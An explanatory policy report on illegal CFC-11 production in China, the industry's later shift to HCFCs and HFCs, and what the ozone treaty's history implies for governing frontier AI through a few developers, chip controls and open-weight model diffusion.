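| Output of each plant | Plants needed for 40,000 tonnes | Plants needed for 70,000 tonnes |
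|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tonnes | 20 | 35 |
| 1,500 tonnes | 27 | 47 |
| 100 tonnes | 400 | 700 |

The middle row seems more plausible given that China's legal industry once had 37 producers of about that size. Hiding that many plants would have been harder than running them openly, but the owners would have needed no new technology and could have sold to nearby foam makers.

Eastern China may also have made less CFC-11 than the panel's worldwide estimate suggests. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that new production added at most 112,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam in the region by 2019. Adding 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year for 2013 to 2018 gives a total of 154,000 tonnes, or about 26,000 a year. Thirteen of the largest micro-plants could have made that much annually. If so, either the rest of the panel's estimate was produced elsewhere or the estimate is too high.

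The evidence from other gases is mixed. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back, which is consistent with local production of CFC-11. CFC-12 emissions could help identify the type of plant, because a conventional plant usually makes both CFC-11 and CFC-12, while a micro-plant can make almost pure CFC-11. Emissions of CFC-12 in eastern China dropped suddenly around 2016, well before the crackdown, so the type of plant remains uncertain. A mixture of small plants and one or two larger ones would fit the evidence best.

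### The crackdown

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, which accounts for roughly 60% of the global drop over that period.

Chinese officials had by then carried out a second national campaign, using portable detectors, and offered rewards to informants. The timing strongly suggests that enforcement worked, although the publicity may have frightened some companies into stopping first. Emissions outside the monitored area fell at about the same time, possibly because the remaining sources were also in China or depended on Chinese suppliers. No measurements confirm this explanation.

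The damage was limited because the episode was short. Chipperfield and colleagues expect it to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

The treaty's members never formally found China in breach. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* (2019), they instead asked any country that discovered it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to report itself. They also encouraged governments to stop companies diverting feedstock to illegal production, and asked scientists to identify gaps in monitoring. China raised its penalties in 2024 and began to monitor production of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

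### What nobody is measuring

The atmospheric network still has gaps. In 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. What happened in Shandong could happen again today in a country far from existing stations, and scientists might see the global rise without being able to locate its source.

Even a good station measures emissions rather than production, and much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still sealed in foam. Scientists also disagree about how fast older foam leaks. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, emissions in 2019 may still have been 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes higher than expected from foam and equipment made before 2010. An excess near the top of that range would allow for a substantial hidden source.

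Emissions inventories are not enough to determine whether CFCs were produced illegally. In *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that China emitted about 2,700 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2024. They calculate emissions from consumption and typical leak rates, so their estimate could easily omit unrecorded production.

Global emissions of several less common CFCs also increased between 2010 and 2020, according to a 2023 study by Western and colleagues cited in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Plugging the Gaps in the Ozone Treaty*. Three of these gases, CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115, are raw materials, intermediates or by-products in making HFCs. The sources of two others, CFC-13 and CFC-112a, are unknown.

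Much of this may be legal. The treaty exempts feedstock because governments assumed very little would escape, but feedstock use grew by 75% between 2000 and 2019. About 34,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year come from chemical production or unexplained sources. The agency's investigators also detected CFCs at the fences of large chemical plants in the United States, including some the companies had not reported. These are big, registered sites, so dispersed production does not explain their leaks.

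### Did dispersion cause the breach?

Prices explain both episodes better than the number of producers does. Smugglers in the 1990s were responding to taxes and to deadlines that differed between countries, and they bought much of their gas from seven Russian factories and a few European ones. Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 when its legal replacement became scarce. The incentive to break the rules would have been the same if the industry had only a few producers.

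Dispersion not only made the culprits harder to find but also made companies more likely to break the law, because a small workshop selling to one of many small foam makers had good reason to expect to get away with it. If China's 50 or so registered producers had been the only possible suppliers, inspectors might have stopped the trade within months. But the business was easy to enter, so others took their place.

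The scattered buyers probably mattered most. Nobody has ruled out that a single large plant made most of the CFC-11, but even that plant would have needed customers that inspectors rarely visited. China had cut the number of legal CFC producers from 37 to none, but had never cut the number of foam makers in the same way.

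## From CFCs to HCFCs and HFCs

Several companies in China and India that closed CFC plants stayed in business by making other fluorine gases. They first expanded production of HCFC-22, which does about 5% as much damage to ozone per tonne as CFC-12, and later of HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, so their producers now face national limits too.

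### A family of reactions

Moving from CFC-12 to HCFC-22, and then to HFC-32, the main gas in new Chinese air conditioners, took little new chemistry. As with CFCs, hydrogen fluoride replaces chlorine with fluorine on a single carbon atom:

CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl (HCFC-22)

CH₂Cl₂ + 2HF → CH₂F₂ + 2HCl (HFC-32)

Chemical companies can make both chlorine compounds on the left by reacting methane with chlorine, as they can the carbon tetrachloride used to produce CFCs. A company with its own chlorine and hydrogen fluoride therefore had most of what it needed to make each new gas, though HFC-134a was a bigger step.

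HCFC-22 is also a raw material for fluoropolymers, a group of heat-resistant plastics. Strong heating turns it into tetrafluoroethylene:

2CHClF₂ → C₂F₄ + 2HCl

Producers then link these molecules into chains to make PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans.

### Six companies

Dongyue, in Shandong, had the largest CFC-12 line on China's 1999 closure list, with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year. Tiger Brokers, an online brokerage, published a forecast that put Dongyue's 2026 HCFC-22 quota at 43,000 tonnes, nearly nine times its old CFC-12 capacity. Dongyue's profit roughly doubled in 2025, according to the news site GMT8 Press.

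Juhua, a state-controlled company in Zhejiang, sold about 340,000 tonnes of refrigerants in 2025, according to the brokerage note *Strong 2025 Results, Refrigerant Boom Expected to Continue* (2026). That is six times the output of China's whole CFC industry in its peak year. In its annual report summary, Juhua (2026) ranks itself first in the world for HFC capacity and quotas.

Sanmei, also in Zhejiang, built its business around hydrogen fluoride. It is unclear whether the company ever made CFCs. Its *Main Operating Data for the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports 80,633 tonnes of refrigerants and 72,777 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. It sold 55% of the hydrogen fluoride and used much of the rest in its own products. Another brokerage note, *Prices of Core Products Keep Rising* (2026), puts Sanmei's share of China's HFC-134a quota at 25%.

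SRF was the first company in India to move into HFCs. According to the IFC, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, by 2022 SRF was the country's largest refrigerant maker and its only producer of HFC-134a and HFC-32, using its own technology for both. Navin Fluorine evidently produced neither gas commercially by then, but it has since begun to make HFC-32.

Gujarat Fluorochemicals also makes HFC-32, along with HCFC-22 and HFC-125, which is used in refrigerant blends. Chemical Weekly's *GFL to expand refrigerant capacity; sets up semiconductor-focused chemicals arm* (2026) reports that the company has a fluorspar mine in Morocco. The mine gives it its own supply of a mineral that Indian producers used to buy abroad.

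### Plants, money, demand and patents

Existing plants probably helped Indian companies more than Chinese ones, because India could keep swing plants that still made HCFC-22. The Chinese company Dongyue had to give up the CFC-12 line on the 1999 list, but it could keep its staff, its suppliers and any separate HCFC-22 plant.

The money paid for closing CFC plants was useful but too small to explain the later growth. At the average Chinese rate of $3.19 per kilogram of annual output, closing Dongyue's line would have brought about $16 million if it ran at full capacity. India's $82 million averaged about $20 million per company, less than the $25 million that one multinational had asked for HFC-134a technology. SRF and Navin Fluorine also began funding their own HFC-134a research several years before India's closure agreement. In 2025, Juhua spent 1.12 billion yuan (about $160 million) on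 research, more than China's entire CFC agreement was worth.

Demand for air conditioners explains the size of the industry much better. Chinese quotas for 2026 limit how much of each gas producers may sell in China. The table combines figures from CHEAA, the association of Chinese appliance makers, and from Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Fluorochemical Industry: Monthly Review, February 2026*.

| Gas | Production quota (tonnes) | For use in China (tonnes) | Share for use in China |
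|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 146,100 | 77,900 | 53% |
| HFC-32 | 281,500 | 185,200 | 66% |
| HFC-134a | 211,500 | 81,600 | 39% |
| HFC-125 | 167,600 | 61,300 | 37% |
| All HFCs | 797,800 | 394,100 | 49% |

The home market accounts for two-thirds of the quota for HFC-32, which almost every air conditioner sold in China now uses. Some of this demand comes from abroad, because China exported 59 million air conditioners in 2025 and the gas inside them counts as Chinese use. For HFC-134a and HFC-125, direct exports matter more than the home market.

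Patents mattered mainly for HFC-134a, and SRF developed its own process for making it before many of those patents had expired. Patents can't explain the growth of HCFC-22, which was already an old product when the CFC phase-out began. Demand therefore explains most of the industry's growth, while skill and raw materials explain why former CFC producers were well placed to meet that demand.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

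HCFC-22 producers also had an unusual source of income. Making HCFC-22 creates a small amount of HFC-23, a gas that warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Producers used to release most of it into the air, although they could burn it fairly cheaply.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations carbon-trading scheme, companies in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions and sold the credits to buyers in industrialized countries. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent (CO₂e). Juhua, Dongyue, SRF and Gujarat Fluorochemicals all earned credits by destroying HFC-23.

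Suppose that a plant produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of HCFC-22, and that a credit sells for $10. The scheme counted HFC-23 as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, an older estimate. Each tonne of HCFC-22 then brings in:

0.03 × 11,700 × $10 = $3,510

By comparison, HCFC-22 sold for about 17,000 yuan (roughly $2,500) a tonne in China in February 2026, so the credits could be worth more than the product. The Chinese government took 65% of the revenue from such projects, but the remaining 35% would still have been about $1,230 per tonne in this example.

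This gave companies a reason to make HCFC-22 just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The scheme's rules reduced the problem by crediting only plants already running before 2005, and only up to their past output. But eligible plants still had good reason to produce up to that ceiling, and little reason to make their process cleaner. Plants were also earning credits in 2009 and 2010, and developing countries' average output in those two years later became the starting point for their HCFC limits. A producer that kept output high for the credits could therefore also have helped raise its country's limit.

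The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. According to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024), China itself then paid to have the gas destroyed, at a rate that fell from 4 yuan per tonne of CO₂e in 2014 to 1 yuan in 2019. On the same assumptions, the subsidy was worth about 1,400 yuan per tonne of HCFC-22 in the first year and 350 yuan in the last. This was enough to help pay for an incinerator but far too little to make the waste gas worth more than the product.

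China ended the subsidy in 2020 and banned the release of HFC-23 from HCFC-22 and HFC production in September 2021. Under the ban, a plant has to stop if its incinerator and storage equipment fail. But scientists advising the treaty's parties calculated that unreported Chinese emissions made up 18% to 55% of the global gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions from 2015 to 2022. Because that period includes little more than a year of the ban, the estimate is better evidence about the subsidy than about the ban.

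### Closing HCFC production

China made 43% of developing countries' CFCs in 1995–97, and by 2013 it made 92% of their HCFCs. In April 2013 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030, except for uses the treaty exempts.

The first $95 million was for the years up to 2016. Nearly half of China's output went to other developing countries, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013), so closing Chinese plants would also reduce supply in those countries.

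The following year, China announced the first closures, of production lines at five companies, none of them Dongyue, Juhua or Sanmei. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) puts the lines' output at 58,864 tonnes and their capacity at 88,000 tonnes, so a third of the capacity was idle. The agreement explicitly paid for retiring this idle capacity. As with CFCs, the payments prevented restarts but also rewarded companies that had built too much.

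The closures were nearly 16% of the production China had agreed to end, which implies a total of about 370,000 tonnes a year. This allows a rough comparison with the CFC agreement:

| | CFCs, 1999 | HCFCs, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to China | $150 million | up to $385 million |
| Annual output to close | 47,000 tonnes | about 370,000 tonnes |
| Cost per kilogram | $3.19 | about $1.04 |
| Cost per kilogram, weighted by ozone damage | $3.19 | about $13 |

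The last figure uses China's HCFC baseline of 29,100 ODP tonnes. Judged only by its benefit to the ozone layer, the HCFC agreement was about four times as expensive as the CFC agreement. It looks much better as climate policy, since the Chinese government estimated that it would prevent 4.3 billion tonnes of CO₂e, at a cost to the fund of about 9 cents a tonne. That estimate may be too favourable, because many users replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which also warm the climate.

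### The feedstock exemption

The HCFC closures apply only to uses such as refrigeration and foam, because the treaty does not count HCFC-22 that companies use as feedstock for fluoropolymers. The Chinese government's *National Plan for Implementing the Montreal Protocol (2025–2030)* likewise limits total production for controlled uses but not for feedstock.

A producer with a shrinking refrigerant quota can therefore keep its plant running by making plastics. By 2022, SRF used HCFC-22 only as a raw material. In 2025, Juhua was building a plant to make 7,000 tonnes of high-performance PTFE a year. Each tonne of PTFE takes at least 1.73 tonnes of HCFC-22, so the plant would need at least 12,100 tonnes a year. That is almost a third of the refrigerant quota that Tiger Brokers forecast for Juhua in 2026, and none of it would count against that quota.

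The fund anticipated this problem. A Chinese plant that takes the fund's money to stop making HCFCs for controlled uses may not switch to making them as feedstock. But this condition does not apply to plants that never receive money, so feedstock production can still grow there.

The exemption makes sense for the ozone layer as long as little HCFC-22 escapes. But making a tonne of HCFC-22 creates about the same amount of HFC-23 whether the HCFC-22 is used in air conditioners or to make nonstick coatings. Feedstock production also keeps plants in working order that their owners could convert to make CFCs. China now licenses companies that sell HCFC-22 as feedstock and requires the larger users to install automatic monitoring.

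### Few producers again

China once had 37 legal CFC producers. Tiger Brokers' forecast for 2026 has a much more concentrated HCFC-22 industry. This is only a forecast, but the cut it predicted in the national quota almost exactly matched the one the environment ministry later announced.

| Company | Forecast HCFC-22 quota (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dongyue | 43,000 | 29% |
| Juhua | 38,100 | 26% |
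| Meilan | 30,200 | 21% |
| Arkema | 8,600 | 6% |
| Sanmei | 7,700 | 5% |
| Others | about 18,500 | 13% |
| Total | 146,063 | 100% |

The three largest companies have 76% of the quota and the five largest have 87%. The Herfindahl index is between about 2,040 and 2,100, depending on how the remaining companies divide their share. Five producers of equal size would have about the same index. If China's 37 CFC producers had been the same size, their index would have been 270. Their sizes varied, so the real figure was higher, but it was almost certainly far below 2,000.

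One of the five, Arkema, is the successor to Atochem, the French company that opposed the ozone treaty. It has only 6% of the quota, so the industry is mostly Chinese-owned.

In the United States, descendants of the old CFC producers still dominate. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, a notice on gases for medical inhalers, divides HFC production allowances among four companies:

| Company | Share of US allowances | Earlier owner of the business |
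|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 50.6% | Allied, later Honeywell |
| Chemours | 22.4% | DuPont |
| Mexichem | 14.9% | ICI |
| Arkema | 12.1% | Atochem |

But the American industry is now much smaller than China's. The 2026 limit on US production is 229.5 million tonnes of CO₂e, according to the Federal Register's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025), while China's limit is 1.853 billion tonnes. Japan allowed its producers about 25.7 million tonnes in 2025, according to METI, its industry ministry. China has 88% of the three countries' combined limits. Its share of world production must be lower, because this comparison leaves out Europe and India and is based on limits rather than output, but it is probably well over half.

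China's limit is still generous. It equals average HFC output in 2020–22 plus 65% of the HCFC baseline, and the first cut, of 10%, is not due until 2029. The Environmental Investigation Agency warns in *China's emissions of climate harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* that this leaves room for emissions to grow.

The limit has nevertheless been very profitable for Chinese producers. Juhua's average refrigerant price rose by 48% in 2025 while its sales volume fell by 3%. Its net profit nearly doubled to 3.78 billion yuan (about $550 million), which is more than the fund will pay China for all its HCFC closures. Sanmei's average price rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026.

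Juhua attributes its higher profit mainly to the quotas, and the results for its other products support this. Most of its chemicals outside the quota system were oversupplied that year, and profits on them fell. Rising demand for refrigerants also contributed, but without quotas, competitors would probably have increased production and kept prices down.

The quotas have also given producers a reason to support enforcement. A Chinese company selling CFCs in the mid-1990s gained little from it, but Juhua's quota loses value whenever somebody sells refrigerant illegally. The company reports that it now works through its trade association against illegal production. Large producers that make many gases benefit most from another rule, which lets companies shift part of their quotas from one HFC to another during the year, provided the total warming effect does not rise.

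### Building for the next limits

Producers are now expanding in products or countries where limits are looser or not yet set. Juhua planned to invest 8.75 billion yuan in 2026, much of it in a new fluorine and chlorine complex in Gansu, where it expects cheaper energy and more room to grow than in Zhejiang. It has also been building a plant to make 6,190 tonnes a year of HFO-1234yf, the gas replacing HFC-134a in car air conditioners. Sanmei has a pilot project for gases of the same generation, GMT8 Press reports. Companies filed the main patents on HFO-1234yf in the early 2000s, so their expiry may be part of the reason for these projects.

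Fluoropolymer production also continues to grow. Yang and Zhang report that Arkema plans to spend $40 million to expand production of the plastic PVDF in Changshu to 25,000 tonnes a year. Yonghe, another Chinese refrigerant maker, is upgrading plants to make 8,800 tonnes of PTFE and related plastics.

Gujarat Fluorochemicals announced in July 2026 that it would add HFC-134a production and use its full entitlement under the treaty, citing demand for air conditioning. India's national limit will depend partly on its HFC output from 2024 to 2026, so production in those years can raise it. But a new plant could hardly raise it much in the six months that remained, so demand is the more likely motive.

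Juhua's plant in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a clearer case of production responding to future limits. The UAE has the same baseline years as India. In 2026 Juhua plans to run the plant at full capacity during what it calls the key period for quotas. It also wants to sell from there to Europe, America and South-East Asia. The plant's 2025 revenue was 461 million yuan, less than 2% of Juhua's total. Still, a large established producer is expanding in a country with later deadlines, which Western CFC producers seem to have done very little in the 1990s.

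## What the case implies for governing AI through a few developers

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, much as about 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this concentration is an advantage, because governments can regulate so few firms without a large increase in staff or expertise, and other developers are likely to follow the leaders' practices.

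Current law relies on the same reasoning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the scheme does not yet cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

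The main objection to governing AI through a few developers is that capabilities spread, as CFC production did, so a law for large developers could cover a shrinking share of the capable models in use. Revenue is also a poor measure of use. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they run Chinese open-weight models and have paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). At Airbnb, these models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

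### The ozone treaty as a precedent

Several authors have cited the Montreal Protocol in support of limits on AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the CFC phase-out to argue for a ban on the largest training runs, but does not address whether governments would accept one. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode, presents the treaty as a hopeful lesson and claims that 198 nations signed it in 1987. In fact, most developing countries, including China and India, joined only after other governments had agreed to pay them. Omitting these payments makes an AI treaty look much cheaper than it would be.

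*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, makes a more careful comparison. It cites the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that governments have done similar things before, not as evidence that an AI treaty would be normal.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows the ozone agreements' two stages, research first and limits later, but reverses their order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Limits on training would apply immediately, and governments would then have five years to agree on when to relax them.

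Sceptics think the ozone problem was too easy to be a guide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and money for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more diverse actors. On a forum page kept by Dlal, one commenter calls ozone an exceptionally easy case because the industry was concentrated and had few plants. Someone points out in reply that AI is concentrated too. Both overlook that the CFC industry later became less concentrated. China alone had 37 producers, and the phase-out still went ahead.

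The table gives a rough judgment on each parallel.

| Feature | CFCs | Frontier AI | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading producers | About 20 companies in the 1980s | A handful of developers | Yes |
| Governments that matter most | Few, even after plants multiplied | Mainly the United States and China | Yes, so far |
| Entry | Cheap for many chemical companies | Expensive to train, cheap to copy | No |
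| Speed of spread | Years | Months | No |
| Trade bans | Worked on gases and appliances | Could work on chips, hardly on files | Partly |
| Payment for closing | Bought the end of a replaceable product | No accepted replacement | Unknown |
| Detecting violations | Air samples | Requires access to chips | No |

### Training a model or copying one

Developers rarely publish what a leading model costs to train, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that a company trains one for three months in a one-gigawatt data centre, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The centre then holds about 714,000 chips. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a worldwide ban on AI far more capable than humans, puts the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, or $31,250 each:

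714,000 × $31,250 = $22 billion

If the chips last four years, three months of training use up a sixteenth of their value, or about $1.4 billion, not counting electricity and salaries. The true cost could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

Downloading an open-weight model, by contrast, is usually free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that anyone can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The user still needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, which cost more than $500,000 in total, though a user could rent them.

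A developer can also copy selected skills through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

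Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. CFC makers in India and South Korea, by contrast, needed no further research from DuPont once they had the process.

Rules for a few leading developers could therefore have more effect in AI than similar rules had on CFCs, because slowing the leaders might also slow their followers. How much more depends on how far Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, which is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If those two people are right, Chinese developers would keep advancing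 even if the American ones stopped.

The copying goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### A lag of months

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
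| General capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks, undated comparison | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, same comparison | 8–10 months |

The first figure is from the research group Epoch AI, and the October and September figures are from its *Open-weight models*. The mid-2026 cyber figure is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that open models look better on tests their developers could have prepared for, so four months may understate how far behind they are.

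It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The lag in cyber skills has shrunk by AISI's tests, which put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly higher in 2026 than in October 2025, when it was about three months.

The House Homeland Security Committee argues that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had earlier tested another Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, and found it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.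 But the disagreement is over a month or two, and any of these lags is far shorter than the ozone treaty's grace period.

Treaty procedures would be far too slow to keep up with open AI models. Parties to the Montreal Protocol review its controls at least every four years, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. If open models trail the frontier by four months, they could catch up with the previous frontier 12 times between reviews.

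Still, the spread of open models depends on the fairly few companies that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. As with CFCs, a single government has authority over those developers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

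If Beijing did so, the supply of new open models could fall sharply, but people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, with no need for new supply. Closing the CFC plants, by contrast, eventually ended the use of CFC-12 because refrigerator repairers needed more of it every year.

### Gases, files and chips

The ozone treaty's trade bans applied to cylinders and refrigerators, which customs officers could inspect, but an AI model crosses the border as a file. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The treaty's parties had a similar problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 they gave up on banning such goods. The customer-support summaries that Airbnb produces with Alibaba's models would be at least as hard to identify.

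Removing a model later is also difficult, though perhaps less so than some reports suggest. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, relays the committees' warning that removal could take years and cost taxpayers billions. That warning draws on the removal of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

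Governments can control chips much more easily than files. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The CFC industry had no such bottleneck, because any country with a chlorine industry could make the main raw material. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to everyone else. Like the ban on selling CFCs to non-members, this would give countries that depend on imports a strong reason to join.

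Cutting off a large country's chip supply could also backfire in the same way, because it leaves the whole home market to local chipmakers and encourages the country's developers to find ways around the shortage. Distillation already helps Chinese companies offset American limits on chip exports, which the US government said in November 2026 it would tighten further.

### Paying without a substitute

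The Multilateral Fund could pay companies to stop making CFCs because the companies gave up only a modest profit and their customers could buy substitutes. Jehn (2026) argues that the major producers backed the phase-out only after they had found substitutes. On that view, an AI treaty has little chance today, because the only substitute for a frontier model is another capable model.

*How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* argues that the alternatives to CFCs were not ready in advance. The surge in patents on substitutes after 1987 mostly supports this. Limits on AI might likewise encourage companies to develop safer systems. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules to try, whereas nobody knows whether a model can be both reliably safe and as useful as the best current ones. Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

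A fund could instead pay owners to give up chips, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid for dismantled reactors. The draft treaty already has inspectors certify that chips have been destroyed. The sums would be much larger, though. The $150 million that China received for its CFC industry would buy 4,800 H100s at $31,250 each. The chips in the one-gigawatt data centre above would cost about 150 times that amount.

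Paying open-weight developers to stop publishing would be cheaper, but it would prevent only future releases, because no inspector could confirm that every copy of an existing model had been deleted. The House Homeland Security Committee wants American companies to offer competitive open models, which might replace the Chinese ones but would not slow the spread of capabilities.

Access to approved models or computing time may be the most realistic thing to offer a country in return for giving up frontier training. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly let countries that gave up nuclear weapons use nuclear power. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends training, shared knowledge and resources for developing countries, citing aid programmes of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. The other members could withdraw access,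 as they could the fund's instalments. But access is worth much less while a free model only months behind is available.

The ozone treaty also exempted essential uses that had no alternatives, subject to time limits and technical review. These exemptions would be easier to copy. The draft AI treaty would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of its executive council agreed.

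### Air samples and chip counts

Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 from air samples, without entering a factory. Training a model releases nothing comparable. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither reveals what its chips are computing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies could easily get around energy monitoring.

The draft treaty therefore relies on counting chips. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully.

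The draft also limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered, would take to reach each limit at 40% of their top speed. The first row is an estimate for the Shanghai distillation project. It assumes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per example, three passes through the data and six operations per parameter per token, for a model with 72 billion parameters.

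| Training | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation project | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 73 minutes |
| Reporting begins | 10²² | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

A hidden cluster of this size would be almost useless for training a large model from scratch, so counting chips could work well against that kind of training. Counting chips would completely miss small distillation projects, but this might matter little if nobody were training stronger models to distil from.

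Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken eight times as many. *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes this a central objection to controlling hardware. To slow such progress, the draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training and even monitor where some researchers work. The ozone treaty had no comparable provisions, and its parties never tried to keep the process for making CFCs secret.

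Chips are easier to track than carbon tetrachloride, because few factories make advanced ones. Inspectors could compare the number made with the number registered to estimate roughly how many were missing. But they would need cooperation from the countries that make and own the chips, whereas air sampling could detect emissions from Shandong without local cooperation. They would also have to work faster, because the rise in CFC-11 emissions took about six years to come to light, and a developer could train many generations of models in that time.

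### Controlling hardware or preparing for diffusion

Supporters of hardware controls think governments can keep the number of frontier developers small. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for binding rules with inspections, because the rewards for breaking a voluntary agreement would be too great. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) expects frontier capability to become more concentrated, but does not expect this to help regulators. It says governments have two to three years to act before reform becomes much harder. The CFC case partly supports this worry, since a few large producers helped block international controls until 1986.

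Others assume that dangerous capabilities will spread. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the best closed models. That time may be short. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. In 2025 it had also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Chip registers would not cover computers with such cards.

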